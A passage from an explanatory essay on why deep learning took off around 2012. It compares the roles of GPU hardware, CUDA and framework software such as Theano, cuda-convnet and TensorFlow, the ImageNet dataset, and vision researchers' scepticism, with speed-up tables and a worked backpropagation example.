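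- **Access patterns.** A GPU runs thousands of threads, each a copy of the same routine working on its own piece of the data. If neighbouring threads read neighbouring locations in memory, the card can fetch everything together. If they read scattered locations, it has to make many separate fetches. When a program stores a matrix row by row, threads that read along a row are therefore fast and threads that read down a column are slow. Each group of eight processors also shared a very fast memory of 16 kilobytes, enough for about 4,000 numbers, and the programmer had to decide what to put there and when.

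A program that ignored these rules could give correct answers and still waste most of the card's computing power. Packages such as CUDAMat, Gnumpy and cuda-convnet later took over this work.

### Networks built around the card

In the next convolutional programs, the chip's hardware shaped the design of the network. Scherer and Behnke (2009), in *Accelerating Large-scale Convolutional Neural Networks with Parallel Graphics Multiprocessors*, merged two kinds of layer that designers normally keep separate, because separate layers would have used too much of the card's memory. They chose 8-by-8-pixel filters partly because 64 weights suited 64 threads. Their GTX 285 had 30 groups of processors, so training ran fastest when the number of images in a batch was a multiple of 30.

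The largest speed-up reported in this period was 95 to 115 times, but the comparison was with a program that used one core of an Intel Core i7. The GPU-trained network had an error rate of 8.6% on NORB, a set of stereo photographs of objects. Other researchers had already reached 5.9% in 2004 with a convolutional network combined with a support vector machine.

Strigl, Kofler and Podlipnig (2010), in *Performance and Scalability of GPU-based Convolutional Neural Networks*, made the fairest comparison because they wrote two versions of the CPU program, one plain and one using Intel's tuned libraries. A GTX 275 GPU trained the largest network they tested 23.7 times as fast as the plain version and 8.3 times as fast as the tuned one. The gain was just 2.2 times on LeNet-5, LeCun's network for reading handwriting, with its usual input of 32 by 32 pixels, so someone who worked only with small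 images of characters had little to gain from a GPU even in 2010.

Their figures also suggest a rough limit on the speedup that hardware alone could provide. The GTX 275 could do at most 1,011 billion operations a second and their four-core processor 90 billion, a ratio of about 11. If the speedup was far greater than that, the CPU program used its processor much less fully than the GPU program used the card. For a single core the ratio would be about 45, so Scherer and Behnke's figure of around 100 is more than twice what the difference between the chips can explain.

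A group at IDSIA, a Swiss AI institute, then used the speed of GPUs to improve accuracy. In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) tested whether plain networks with many layers really failed, as many people believed, or just needed more training. They trained fully connected networks with ordinary backpropagation, stretching and rotating the MNIST digits in new ways before every pass, on a GTX 280 that was about 40 times as fast as a CPU. Their largest network had 12 million weights and misread 35 of the 10,000 test digits, an error rate of 0.35%. The previous record was 0.39%, from a more complex method. Training took nearly five days and would have taken about six months on a CPU.

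This is good evidence for the hardware account. The algorithm was decades old and the images were public, so what was new was mostly the computing power. Cireşan and colleagues agreed, writing that hardware progress "may be more important than advances in algorithms and software". But they also wrote several CUDA kernels by hand to get that power, and they beat the old record by only four digits in 10,000.

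In 2011 the group moved to convolutional networks, using GTX 480s and GTX 580s. Krizhevsky later used the GTX 580 for AlexNet. *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2011) reports speed-ups of 10 to 60 times over a compiler-optimised CPU program. The networks had an error rate of 0.35% on MNIST and set new records of 2.53% on NORB and 19.51% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

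They used the speed to train many networks as well as larger ones. The NORB figure is an average over 100 networks that differed only in their random starting weights. At 35 minutes per pass through the data and about five passes per network, training all 100 comes to roughly 12 days on one card, compared with about two years on the CPU.

Cireşan and colleagues also wrote that previous convolutional networks on GPUs were "hard-coded to satisfy GPU hardware constraints", whereas users of their own program could change the number of layers, the filter sizes and the connections. This criticism fits Chellapilla, Puri and Simard's program, which Strigl and colleagues describe as limited to one particular network. It fits Strigl and colleagues' program less well, because they had set out to support any convolutional network and had published their code. The conference version, *Flexible, High Performance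 Convolutional Neural Networks for Image Classification*, adds Strigl and colleagues' program to the list of earlier work but widens the criticism to include programs that used general-purpose libraries.

The flexibility matters because, if every new design means rewriting the GPU code, a fast card saves computer time but takes more programmer time. Newer Nvidia hardware replaced some of this programming work. The GTX 480 had a cache that handled much of the memory management automatically, and the IDSIA group relied on it instead of tuning by hand, which they called slow and error-prone. Switching to that card from a GTX 285 made their program two to three times as fast and also simpler to write.

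Later in 2011, a set of GPU-trained networks from the IDSIA group won a contest in recognising traffic signs. In his survey *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), Jürgen Schmidhuber, a member of the group, calls this the first superhuman result in visual pattern recognition in a controlled competition. The people the organisers tested had an error rate of 1.19%. The win came a year before AlexNet, though the task was much narrower than recognising 1,000 kinds of object.

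### Eight years or three

The speed-ups for training look different when sorted by the kind of CPU program they were measured against. Where a team gave results for both plain and tuned CPU code, the last column compares the GPU with the tuned code.

| Year | Work | Card | Gain over plain CPU code | Gain over tuned CPU libraries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Steinkraus and colleagues | GeForce 6800 Ultra | 1.3 to 3.3 | 0.6 to 1.5 |
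| 2006 | Chellapilla, Puri and Simard | Not named | 3.1 to 4.1 | About 1.3 |
| 2009 | Raina and colleagues | GTX 280 | Not given | 12 to 72, or about 10 with local connections |
| 2009 | Scherer and Behnke | GTX 285 | 95 to 115 | Not given |
| 2010 | Strigl and colleagues | GTX 275 | 3.3 to 23.7 | 1.8 to 8.3 |
| 2010 | Cireşan and colleagues | GTX 280 | About 40 | Not given |
| 2011 | Cireşan and colleagues | GTX 480 and 580 | 10 to 60 | Not given |

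In 2005 and 2006, researchers could get most of the available speedup by installing a good CPU library, without writing shaders, so it was sensible to ignore GPUs. By 2009, GPUs trained large networks around ten times faster than tuned CPU code, or more, and no CPU library could match them.

AlexNet came eight years after Oh and Jung's demonstration, seven after the first training on a GPU, and only three after the first large speed-ups. In those three years, the IDSIA group broke the record for digit recognition in 2010 and the records for two sets of object photographs in 2011, then won the traffic-sign contest. This looks like ordinary research moving towards harder problems. The delay is therefore strong evidence against the claim that any programmable GPU was enough, but only weak evidence against the claim that deep learning needed GPUs as fast as those of 2009. The delay doesn't show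 whether a card from 2009 could have trained AlexNet.

The 2009 results weaken the argument that GPUs were still too slow that year, which relies on Thompson and colleagues' estimate of a 5 to 15 times speedup. Raina and colleagues measured speedups of up to 72 times for deep belief networks. The same paper reports 5 to 15 times for sparse coding, a different learning method, and Thompson and colleagues' range may well come from there. If it does, the GPU's advantage in training neural networks grew less between 2009 and 2012 than their figures suggest, and slow GPUs explain less of the delay during those three years.

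The jump between 2006 and 2009 is harder to attribute to hardware or software. Nvidia's G80 chip, released in 2006, was the first that CUDA could program, and Strigl and colleagues note that its new design also suited general calculation better than earlier chips did. Researchers got a better chip and a better way to program it at almost the same time. Separating the two effects would require running the same network as a shader program and as a CUDA program on one card, such as the GTX 280.

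## The case for software

By 2009 anyone with a few hundred dollars could buy a fast GPU, but few people could program one. The case for software is that this shortage of skill limited the spread of deep learning more than any shortage of chips did. Each new layer of software let a larger group of people train networks on GPUs, first programmers who knew C and later people who knew only some Python and almost no machine learning.

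### What CUDA replaced

Nvidia engineers Nickolls, Buck and colleagues (2008) wrote in *Scalable Parallel Programming with CUDA* that the difficulties of using graphics commands to run other calculations on GPUs "are legend". CUDA let programmers write those calculations in C instead.

The example multiplies every number in a list x by a constant a and adds the results to a second list, y. On an ordinary processor, a loop works through the lists one position at a time. In CUDA, the programmer replaces the loop with a routine for a single position, and the card runs that routine in one thread per position. The threads are grouped into blocks, each with 256 threads in this example. Each thread finds its position by multiplying its block's number by 256 and adding its own number within the block. For lists of 1,000 numbers, the program launches four blocks, or 1,024 threads, and a one-line check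 stops the last 24 from doing anything.

CUDA also let threads cooperate, which shaders could not do. The threads in a block share a small, fast memory and can wait for one another. To add up a list, each thread adds a few of the numbers and puts its subtotal in the shared memory. When all threads finish, one combines the subtotals. Shader programmers had needed several passes over the screen to do this.

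CUDA does not allow blocks to depend on one another, so the card can run them in any order and as many at a time as it has room for. The same compiled program therefore ran on every CUDA card then on sale, from those that handled 768 threads at once to those that handled 12,288. Microprocessor Report, a trade newsletter about chip design, pointed out in January 2008 that this saved programmers from having to learn a new GPU design every couple of years.

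The newsletter also described the work still left to programmers. They had to decide how to divide their data among blocks and threads, and Nvidia advised them to keep about 5,000 threads running at once. The number that could run at once depended partly on how many registers (the processor's fastest storage slots) each thread used. Nvidia supplied a spreadsheet to help calculate this number and ran classes to retrain programmers.

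When NVIDIA announced the first public version of CUDA in 2007, it promised that CUDA would open the GPU to "virtually any developer". That was true only of developers willing to learn how to program with it. NVIDIA now advises in its current CUDA guide that using an existing library is often faster and more productive than writing the same routines from scratch.

### Python on the GPU in Toronto

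Two and a half years after CUDA's release, most machine-learning researchers were still not using GPUs. Mnih (2009), in *CUDAMat*, called adoption "somewhat slow" and found this surprising, because many learning algorithms consist of matrix operations that are easy to run in parallel. Conversations with other researchers had convinced Mnih that the perceived difficulty of programming GPUs was "a big hurdle". This is some of the best direct evidence for the software account, since Mnih was writing three years before AlexNet and not explaining the boom in hindsight. Mnih may have had a reason to emphasize the hurdle, because the paper presented a tool meant to remove it, but the tool was free.

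CUDAMat is a package for Python, a language that many researchers already knew. It keeps matrices in the GPU's memory and has commands to multiply, add and apply functions to them. Mnih reported that several common learning algorithms ran up to 50 times as fast with CUDAMat as in NumPy, Python's standard package for arrays, or in MATLAB, a commercial package for technical computing. The company AccelerEyes already sold Jacket, an add-on that ran MATLAB programs on GPUs, but Mnih knew of no free equivalent that people could use without detailed knowledge of the GPU.

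CUDAMat users didn't have to write CUDA, but they had to set aside memory for each result and specify where each command should put its answer. *Gnumpy* (Tieleman, 2010), a package built on top of CUDAMat, removed this chore by imitating NumPy. Users could often move a NumPy program to the GPU by changing little more than the line that loads the package.

Tieleman printed the same training program in a CUDAMat version and a Gnumpy version. It uses handwritten digits to train a restricted Boltzmann machine, a network with one hidden layer that learns from unlabelled data. The CUDAMat version has 61 statements and the Gnumpy version has 32. The part that repeats for every batch of examples takes 27 statements in CUDAMat and 12 in Gnumpy.

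| Job | With CUDAMat | With Gnumpy |
|---|---|---|
| Compute the hidden neurons | Three commands: multiply the matrices, add the constants, apply the neuron function | One expression that reads like the formula |
| Work out the change to the weights | Three commands in different parts of the loop | One line |
| Store intermediate results | Three matrices, created in advance | Automatic |
| Start and stop the GPU's maths library | Explicit commands | Automatic |

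The packages explain only part of the difference. Different people wrote the two versions, as Tieleman noted, and the CUDAMat program also times itself and saves its result to a file. But the Gnumpy program is much closer to the mathematics, and a researcher with a new idea has fewer lines to change.

Tieleman listed five papers that had already used CUDAMat, less than eight months after Mnih's report:

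- Mohamed, Dahl and Hinton (2009), on recognising the sounds of speech.
- Ranzato and Hinton (2010), on modelling the pixels of images.
- Ranzato, Krizhevsky and Hinton (2010), on modelling natural images with a related method.
- Martens and Sutskever (2010), on drawing samples from a class of statistical models in parallel.
- Mnih and Hinton (2010), on finding roads in aerial photographs.

All three members of the AlexNet team appear in this list. Sutskever also wrote the package that let Gnumpy programs run on computers without a GPU. The Toronto group had therefore spent at least two years trying ideas on GPUs through Python before it won the ImageNet contest. The first paper applied deep networks to speech, a field that turned to deep learning before AlexNet's win, so software may have contributed to that early shift too. The list is weaker evidence about other universities, because every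 paper on it came from the group where CUDAMat's author worked.

### Krizhevsky's convolution code

CUDAMat had no command for convolution, and Krizhevsky wrote that code by hand. An early program, described on Krizhevsky's web page, trained a network with one convolutional layer and worked only with colour images of 32 by 32 pixels and filters of 8 by 8. On a GTX 280, it ran about 140 times as fast as a C version on an Intel processor. Krizhevsky suspected that the gap would shrink if Intel added convolution to its tuned library.

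The next program, *cuda-convnet*, dates from June 2011, more than a year before the contest, and anyone with the right card could download and run it. Its convolutions were several times faster than the earlier ones, and it was much more general. Users could specify networks with any number of layers, connected in any pattern without loops, and had to edit the CUDA code only to add a new type of layer. The project page lists an 18% error rate on CIFAR-10 after 20 minutes of training on unaltered images, which beat the IDSIA group's 2011 record of 19.51%.

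Krizhevsky's public code required a GTX 400 or 500 card, or an equivalent from the same generation. As of March 2012 it accepted only square images, and he did not release a version that could train on several GPUs until July 2014. A reader of the AlexNet paper in 2013 could therefore use the code to train similar networks, but not to split one across two cards the way the Toronto team had.

Other people built Krizhevsky's routines into their own tools, and AccelerEyes adopted some of his earlier ones. *3x faster convolutions in Theano* (2014), a blog tutorial, explained how to call cuda-convnet's convolutions from Theano, a Python package from the University of Montreal. Doing so tripled the speed of a standard example. People who followed the tutorial benefited from Krizhevsky's CUDA code without having to understand it.

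### Derivatives by hand

Cuda-convnet came with a tool for finding mistakes in derivatives. It changed a weight very slightly, measured how much the error changed, and compared the result with the derivative from the program's formulas. Researchers needed such checks because they usually worked out the formulas themselves. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015), a survey, describes this manual work as slow and prone to error. Checking every weight in AlexNet would have meant running the network more than 60 million times, so people could test only a few.

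A network with one neuron in each of two layers is enough to show what the work involves. The input is x and the correct answer is t:

1. a = w₁ · x
2. h = max(0, a)
3. y = w₂ · h
4. E = (y − t)²

Training needs the derivative of E with respect to each weight. The chain rule gives

- ∂E/∂w₂ = 2(y − t) · h
- ∂E/∂w₁ = 2(y − t) · w₂ · x if a is positive, and 0 if a is negative.

Suppose x = 2, t = 1, w₁ = 3 and w₂ = 0.5. Then a and h are both 6, y is 3 and the error is 4. The derivatives are 24 for w₂ and 4 for w₁. With a learning rate of 0.01, the new weights are w₂ = 0.26 and w₁ = 2.96. The network's output falls from 3 to about 1.54, and the error falls from 4 to about 0.29.

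This takes a few minutes for a network with two weights, but a researcher with a real network has to do it for every kind of layer, in matrix form, and then turn the formulas into fast code.

### How a framework finds the derivatives

A framework with automatic differentiation needs only the forward calculation. It records each operation, then works backwards through the record to compute the derivatives. The table shows the same example. The framework fills in the last column from the bottom up, because each row uses the derivative from the row below it.

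| Recorded operation | Value | Derivatives found on the way back |
|---|---|---|
| a = w₁ · x | 6 | ∂E/∂w₁ = 2 · x = 4 |
| h = max(0, a) | 6 | ∂E/∂a = 2 · 1 = 2, since a is positive |
| y = w₂ · h | 3 | ∂E/∂w₂ = 4 · h = 24, and ∂E/∂h = 4 · w₂ = 2 |
| d = y − t | 2 | ∂E/∂y = 4 · 1 = 4 |
| E = d² | 4 | ∂E/∂d = 2 · d = 4 |

The answers match those found by hand. The framework needs only a short rule for each type of operation, not a formula for the whole network. The rule for multiplication, for instance, is to multiply the derivative that arrives from below by the other factor. The framework's developers write each rule once, and every user's network can then use it.

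*Theano* (Al-Rfou, Alain and colleagues, 2016) explains why these rules need little computation even for large layers. If 4,096 neurons apply max(0, a), a full table of how each output depends on each input would have 16.8 million entries, nearly all of them zero. The rule multiplies each of the 4,096 incoming derivatives by 1 or 0 without building the table.

The savings are largest when a design changes. Suppose the researcher makes both layers share a single weight w, much as networks for text reuse the same weights at every word. Now w affects the error through both layers, and the correct derivative adds the two contributions: 2(y − t) · (h + w · x). With x = 2, t = 1 and w = 1, the derivative is 8. Someone who updates the old formulas but forgets one contribution gets 4. The program still runs, and the error still falls because the sign is right, so the mistake can easily go unnoticed.

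With a framework, a researcher changes one line of the forward calculation to try a new design. *TensorFlow* (Abadi, Barham et al., 2016) describes how the framework finds every path from the error back to a weight and adds up the contributions. Trying a new design then takes minutes of typing instead of days of algebra and debugging, so a researcher can try more designs that will probably fail.

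Automatic differentiation cannot explain the first wave of adoption. A year and a half after AlexNet's win, *Automatic Differentiation of Algorithms for Machine Learning* (2014) described the technique as "underused, if not unknown" among machine-learning researchers. Many early users relied instead on ready-made layers, whose derivative formulas a specialist had worked out by hand. These layers were enough for anyone who wanted a standard network, and automatic differentiation mattered more to people inventing new ones.

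### What each framework took over

The main packages removed different parts of the work, so they helped different people.

| Package | Work it removed | Who gained most |
|---|---|---|
| Theano (in development from 2008) | Deriving gradients, writing GPU code | Researchers inventing new models |
| Torch7 (2011) | Writing standard layers and their GPU routines | Researchers willing to learn the language Lua |
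| Caffe (2013) | Programming a standard image network | People applying known designs to their own images |
| cuDNN (2014) | Tuning convolutions for each new chip | Developers of other frameworks |
| TensorFlow (2015) | Dividing a network among many machines | Teams with large models or products to run |
| Keras (2015) | Expressing layers as mathematics | Programmers new to machine learning |
| PyTorch (2017) | Planning the whole calculation before running it | Researchers with irregular or changing designs |

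Theano let users write formulas in Python and compiled them for an ordinary processor or a GPU, depending on one setting. It automatically handled the copying between main memory and the GPU, which Raina and colleagues had planned by hand in 2009. It also rewrote some formulas that were correct on paper but gave wrong results on a computer. For example, if x is 10⁻¹⁰, a GPU working with 32-bit numbers rounds 1 + x to exactly 1, so log(1 + x) comes out as 0. Theano replaced the expression with a routine that gives the right answer, 10⁻¹⁰.

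Theano's drawbacks were a compilation step before anything ran and the need for a special construct to write loops. Al-Rfou and colleagues mention that one improvement cut the compilation of some nested loops from hours to minutes. Theano also worked with formulas rather than layers, so other developers wrote simpler packages on top of it, including Lasagne and Keras. Theano's development ended in 2017, according to *Unveiling the frontiers of deep learning* (2023).

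**Torch7 and Caffe.** Both packages offered ready-made layers with built-in derivatives. Al-Rfou and colleagues note that Torch7 did not originally supply derivatives for elementary operations, so anyone who invented a new kind of layer still had to work them out. Jia and colleagues made Caffe more convenient by letting users describe a network in a text file, without programming, and switch between processor and GPU with a single function call. Caffe moved data to and from the GPU as needed. However, adding a new type of layer meant writing C++ code for both the forward and the backward pass.

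By 2014 the developers of Theano, Torch7 and Caffe were each tuning their own convolution routines. Nvidia took over this job with cuDNN, a library that any framework could call. Chetlur and colleagues found that it made Caffe 36% faster on a standard network, which cuts training time by about a quarter. Engineers at Baidu measured a 30% gain on a set of convolutional layers. cuDNN ran at 0.8 to 2.25 times the speed of cuda-convnet2, Krizhevsky's latest code, so a skilled individual could still beat Nvidia in some cases. Krizhevsky's code slowed down badly on batches of 64 images or fewer, while cuDNN kept 86% of its top speed on batches of 16.

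Later versions brought larger gains. Abadi and colleagues report that the fourth release ran several popular image networks two to four times as fast as the second. They also reproduce an independent benchmark in which every framework ran on the same Titan X card:

| Framework | AlexNet, milliseconds per training step | GoogLeNet, milliseconds per training step |
|---|---|---|
| Caffe, with its own convolution routines | 324 | 1,935 |
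| Torch | 81 | 470 |
| TensorFlow | 81 | 445 |
| Neon, with routines in hand-written assembly language | 87 | 270 |

Torch and TensorFlow both used cuDNN, and Abadi and colleagues attribute most of Caffe's disadvantage to its simpler routines. Better software made AlexNet four times as fast and GoogLeNet, a 2014 network from Google, up to seven times as fast on the same chip. Hardware therefore doesn't explain the whole speed-up of GPU training. The benchmark also shows how specialists' work reached people who had never written CUDA, who could get nearly the speed of an expert's code by choosing the right framework.

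Google released TensorFlow as open-source software in November 2015. In the white paper *TensorFlow*, Abadi, Agarwal and colleagues (2015) described programs that could run with little or no change on anything from a phone to hundreds of machines. The software assigned operations to machines and added the communication between them. Coates and colleagues had done this sort of work by hand for their 16-server network in 2013.

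Google's reasons for building TensorFlow are useful evidence because few organisations had more computers. Its previous system, DistBelief, relied on C++ code that most of its users did not feel able to change. Abadi and colleagues call that complexity "a barrier to entry". Their example is momentum, a common training method that carries over part of each previous step into the next. In Tieleman's Gnumpy program, adding momentum takes one short term in each of three lines. In DistBelief, it meant changing the C++ code of the servers that stored the weights. So even at a company with plenty of hardware and many good engineers, software determined which experiments most people could run.

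François Chollet released Keras in 2015 and credited much of its success to its ease of use. He wrote *Deep Learning with Python* (Manning, 2017), which teaches deep learning through Keras, for engineers and students who knew some Python but had no significant knowledge of machine learning. A practical book for such readers would have been hard to write in 2012, because training a convolutional network on a GPU then usually meant working with CUDA or research code.

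PyTorch runs a line such as y = w · h immediately, whereas Theano and the original TensorFlow added the multiplication to a plan that the program carried out later. In those earlier systems, mistakes tended to appear only when the plan ran, and ordinary debugging tools were little help. Paszke and colleagues wanted every part of a model to be a normal Python program, so that users could print intermediate results, write ordinary loops and make the network behave differently for each example. PyTorch makes a new record of the operations on every run and uses it to compute the gradients.

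Chainer, an earlier framework, already worked this way, but Paszke and colleagues argue that it was slower. They were willing to give up 10% of the speed for a much simpler package, but not half of it. Much of their effort went into details that most users never notice, such as reusing the graphics card's memory so that the program does not have to wait each time it frees some.

### An illustrative cost calculation

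A rough calculation with assumed figures shows why the software account is plausible. A hypothetical research group that wants to train a convolutional network on its own images needs one $500 graphics card and a programmer who costs $5,000 a month.

| | Writing the code from scratch | Using a library |
|---|---|---|
| Graphics card | $500 | $500 |
| Programming | 6 months, $30,000 | 2 weeks, about $2,500 |
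| Total | $30,500 | $3,000 |

The card makes up less than 2% of the first project's cost. If Nvidia gave it away, the group would save $500, while the library saves the group $27,500, or 90% of the total. A library also has to be written only once. If a thousand groups use it, they save $27.5 million between them, enough to pay for developing a very good library.

Six months is a guess, but it fits the months that Jia and colleagues gave for replicating a published network. The blogger nghiaho12 (2013), who chose to write everything in order to understand it, describes spending a few months on convolutional networks, mostly learning how they worked and writing the code. The first version ran on an ordinary processor and was too slow for serious use, and the CUDA version that followed was simple and lightly optimised. If the work took only one month, the library would still save $2,500 of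 the $5,500 total.

The calculation leaves out the benefit of having a GPU at all. Without one, the group's training runs might take months instead of days, and no library would make the project practical. But the figures do show that for a small group that could already buy a suitable card, easier programming would have made a large difference and cheaper cards very little. The reverse is true for a company training on thousands of GPUs, because it can spread the programmer's salary over all its machines, so hardware makes up most of its costs.

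### Does CUDA belong to the hardware?

Supporters of the hardware account can reasonably claim CUDA for their side. NVIDIA (2008) described CUDA in a presentation as "co-designed hardware and software". The chips that Nvidia introduced in 2006 had shared memory for each group of processors, a single instruction that makes threads wait for one another, and circuits that create and schedule threads automatically. CUDA depended on these features, which the card that Oh and Jung used in 2004 lacked. On this view, the compiler was one part of a better product that Nvidia sold from 2007.

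Hardware and software could fairly share the credit for CUDA. If all of CUDA counts as hardware, the case for software loses only its lowest layer. Mnih, Tieleman and the developers of Theano and Caffe worked at universities, and their packages made existing cards easier to use. The Titan X benchmark compares different software on the same chip, so the hardware cannot explain the differences in its results. CuDNN is harder to classify because Nvidia developed it to make its cards more attractive, but it also sped up cards that people already owned.

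AlexNet is a more serious problem for the software account, because its creators did not rely on an existing framework. If the most important result in the field needed only CUDA and a talented programmer, later packages may seem merely convenient. Defenders of the software account can reply that it mainly explains the spread of deep learning, not the breakthrough, and that thousands of teams could not each find a programmer like Krizhevsky. The objection also understates how much software the breakthrough required, since cuda-convnet was in effect a framework that the Toronto team had to build first.

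Another difficulty is that usable software existed well before the boom. By the middle of 2010, a researcher who knew Python could train a network on a GPU with Gnumpy or Theano, yet computer vision as a field did not switch to neural networks for another two years. GPUs were also on sale for years before the boom, so the same objection applies to both explanations. Defenders of the software explanation can answer that the early packages suited fully connected networks better than convolutional ones, and that Theano's own convolutions were still only a third as fast as Krizhevsky's in 2014. This explains part of the delay in image recognition, but not why so few vision researchers were asking for better tools in 2010. Most of them did not expect neural networks to beat the methods they already had, and easier software gives people little reason to adopt a method they think will fail.

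## The case for data and for proof that it worked

In 2010, a computer-vision researcher with a fast GPU and free software still lacked a collection of reliably labelled photographs big enough to train a large network, and a good reason to expect that such a network would beat the existing methods.

### How Li's team built ImageNet

Fei-Fei Li started work on ImageNet at Princeton in 2007. Li had already built Caltech 101, a collection of about 9,000 images in 101 categories, and had noticed that vision programs did better with larger and more varied training sets. A mentor warned that Li had taken the idea "way too far", according to Timothy B. Lee in Understanding AI.

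Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009), in *ImageNet*, describe how they collected the images:

1. They took their categories from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, so that a river bank and a financial bank are separate entries.
2. They sent each category's synonyms to several image search engines, then repeated the search with extra words ("whippet dog" as well as "whippet") and in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. Each category ended up with more than 10,000 candidates on average. Only about one search result in ten showed the right thing, so 10,000 candidates might contain 1,000 usable photographs.
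3. They paid people through Mechanical Turk to compare the candidates with a definition and pick out the correct ones. Several people judged each image independently.
4. They set the number of votes separately for each category. If two people agreed that a photograph showed a cat, it did so 97% of the time. For a Burmese cat the figure was only 83%, so the team collected more votes.

A separate group then checked a sample of 80 categories and found 99.7% of the images correctly labeled. The 2009 version had 3.2 million images in 5,247 categories, including 147 kinds of dog.

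Li and Jia Deng first planned to hire Princeton undergraduates, but calculated that the students would need more than 18 years to do the work. Mechanical Turk cut this to two years. By the end, Li's laboratory had paid three people to look at each of 14 million images and had nearly run out of money.

### Why a large network needed so many labels

In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky and colleagues give a rough way to compare the size of a training set with the size of a network. A label chosen from 1,000 options carries about 10 bits of information, because ten yes-or-no questions can single out one of 1,024 options. The contest's 1.2 million training labels therefore carry about 12 million bits. AlexNet had 60 million weights, so the labels supplied only a fifth of a bit per weight, and the team had to work hard to stop the network from memorising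 its examples.

The same calculation for Caltech 101 gives about 60,000 bits. That is one bit per weight for LeCun's 1998 network, but only a thousandth of a bit per weight for AlexNet. The measure is crude, since it ignores the structure of the images and the constraints of convolution. But it suggests why someone who trained a very large network on the datasets of the mid-2000s would probably have got a bad result and blamed the method.

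It is less clear that the labels had to be so accurate. An earlier collection, Tiny Images, had 80 million pictures taken straight from search engines. Deng and colleagues thought 10 to 25% of them might be correctly labelled. That would be 8 to 20 million, about as many as ImageNet eventually had, but nobody knew which ones they were, and each picture was only 32 pixels square. To imitate Tiny Images, Deng and colleagues shrank unchecked candidates for ImageNet to that size. A simple program that recognised objects by finding similar pictures did worse with these than with the checked images.

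Later evidence suggests that neural networks did not need data as clean as ImageNet's. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes ImageNot, a collection of noisy web pictures that resembles ImageNet only in size. Researchers trained the main networks of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, and the networks ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. A large, messy collection might therefore have been enough to distinguish good networks from bad ones. The comparison included only neural networks, though, so it doesn't show whether they would have beaten support vector machines as clearly on noisy data.

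The dates count against the idea that data was the main shortage. ImageNet came out in 2009, and 11 teams entered the first contest in 2010. Fewer entered in 2011, and nobody submitted a deep neural network until a Toronto team entered AlexNet in 2012. That team ran most of its experiments on the images from the 2010 contest, because the organisers had released the test labels only for that year. Those images had been available for two years, so a lack of labelled images can explain why the breakthrough didn't come in 2007, but not why it didn't come in 2011.

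### Three unfashionable projects, or thousands of small advances

Lee argues that three unfashionable projects had to come together. Hinton had spent decades on neural networks while most of the field ignored them, Jensen Huang had committed Nvidia to CUDA, and Li had built a dataset, ImageNet, that most colleagues thought absurdly large. Investors disliked Huang's project. Nvidia's share price had fallen by 70% by the end of 2008, and CUDA downloads peaked in 2009 and declined for three years. Li got only a poster session for ImageNet at a 2009 conference, and started the contest to attract attention.

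This account explains why almost nobody saw the boom coming, but it is less useful for ranking the causes. All three projects had produced something usable by 2009, and it took another three years for one team to combine them. AlexNet needed all three, but we can't infer from that which was scarce. Speech researchers turned to deep learning without ImageNet. The fall in CUDA downloads suggests that many people who could have used GPUs didn't want to, but the figures cover every field that used CUDA, so they are weak evidence about machine learning in particular.

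Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, spreads the credit much more widely. In 2022 he revisited LeCun's 1989 network. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024), a history of AI research, quotes his conclusion that "not much has changed in 33 years on the macro level" apart from size. If the design and the training method already existed, he reasoned, the credit belongs to thousands of engineers. Some made chips faster and hard drives bigger, and others wrote CUDA or built the image search and the labelling marketplace that Li's team relied on. The Toronto team did the "final assembly". Karpathy also asked what could have brought AlexNet forward by ten years and could not think of any single thing.

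Karpathy is probably right about the long run. But every vision group had access to cheap hard drives and image search in 2010, so these cannot explain why one group succeeded and the others did not try. When a result needs a hundred inputs, its date depends on the last few to arrive, and listing all hundred does not show which came last.

### New training methods

New training methods were among the last inputs to arrive. Vinod Nair and Hinton introduced rectified linear units, which compute max(0, x), under that name in 2010. Older networks often used the logistic function, whose derivative is never more than 1/4. Backpropagation multiplies these derivatives together, so over seven hidden layers the training signal could shrink by a factor of 4⁷, or 16,384, before counting the effect of the weights. A rectified linear unit has a derivative of 1 whenever its input is positive, so it doesn't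 shrink the signal.

Hinton's group published dropout in July 2012, three months before the contest results. Dropout amounts to training a huge number of overlapping networks and averaging their predictions, but it takes far less computation than training them separately.

Better initialisation also dates from 2010, when Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio showed how to scale each layer's starting weights to its size so that signals neither fade nor explode. The AlexNet team used a simpler method, drawing all the starting weights from one narrow distribution. They also set some of the added constants to 1 so that the rectified linear units would start with positive inputs and learn from the beginning.

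Dropout came too late for the 2011 contest. Still, the IDSIA group had set its 2010 record for handwritten digits with ordinary backpropagation on a GPU, so deep networks could win on easier tasks without any of these methods. The methods were also simple enough that researchers could have found them sooner if more people had been training large networks.

### A method few people believed in

At about the time of AlexNet, the leading computer-vision conference rejected a paper by LeCun and collaborators on the grounds that it used neural networks and so offered no insight into how to design a vision system, according to Krizhevsky and colleagues' prologue to the 2017 reprint of the AlexNet paper. Most vision researchers then thought that a good system needed careful design by someone who understood the task, and that showing labelled pictures to a network would never be enough.

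Jitendra Malik of the University of California, Berkeley, was one of the sceptics. Malik (2017), in *Technical Perspective*, an introduction to the reprint in *Communications of the ACM*, recalls a joke that the words "neural networks" in a title lowered a paper's chances at NIPS, the main conference on neural networks and machine learning. Malik told Hinton that to convince vision researchers he would need results on the real-world datasets they used. Those researchers regarded MNIST and CIFAR-10 as toys, and the datasets they took seriously, such as Caltech 101, were too small to train a large network. Neural-network researchers therefore could not prove their case until ImageNet provided a large dataset that vision researchers took seriously.

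The IDSIA group's experience supports Malik's point. Its record-breaking networks of 2011 resembled AlexNet and ran on the same model of graphics card, yet vision researchers switched to deep learning only after AlexNet won on ImageNet. The harder task and very large winning margin may explain part of the difference, but the IDSIA results show that a fast GPU, working code and a broken record were not enough to persuade the field.

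Even the ImageNet win did not settle the matter at once. Malik, who saw the Toronto team present it, remembers a debate afterwards about whether the result was fragile, whether other groups could reproduce it, and whether it would extend to harder tasks such as locating each object in a picture. Both sceptics and believers set out to test it. Within a year or two, Ross Girshick and colleagues had adapted the network to find objects in PASCAL VOC, another dataset the field respected, and beaten the best existing systems.

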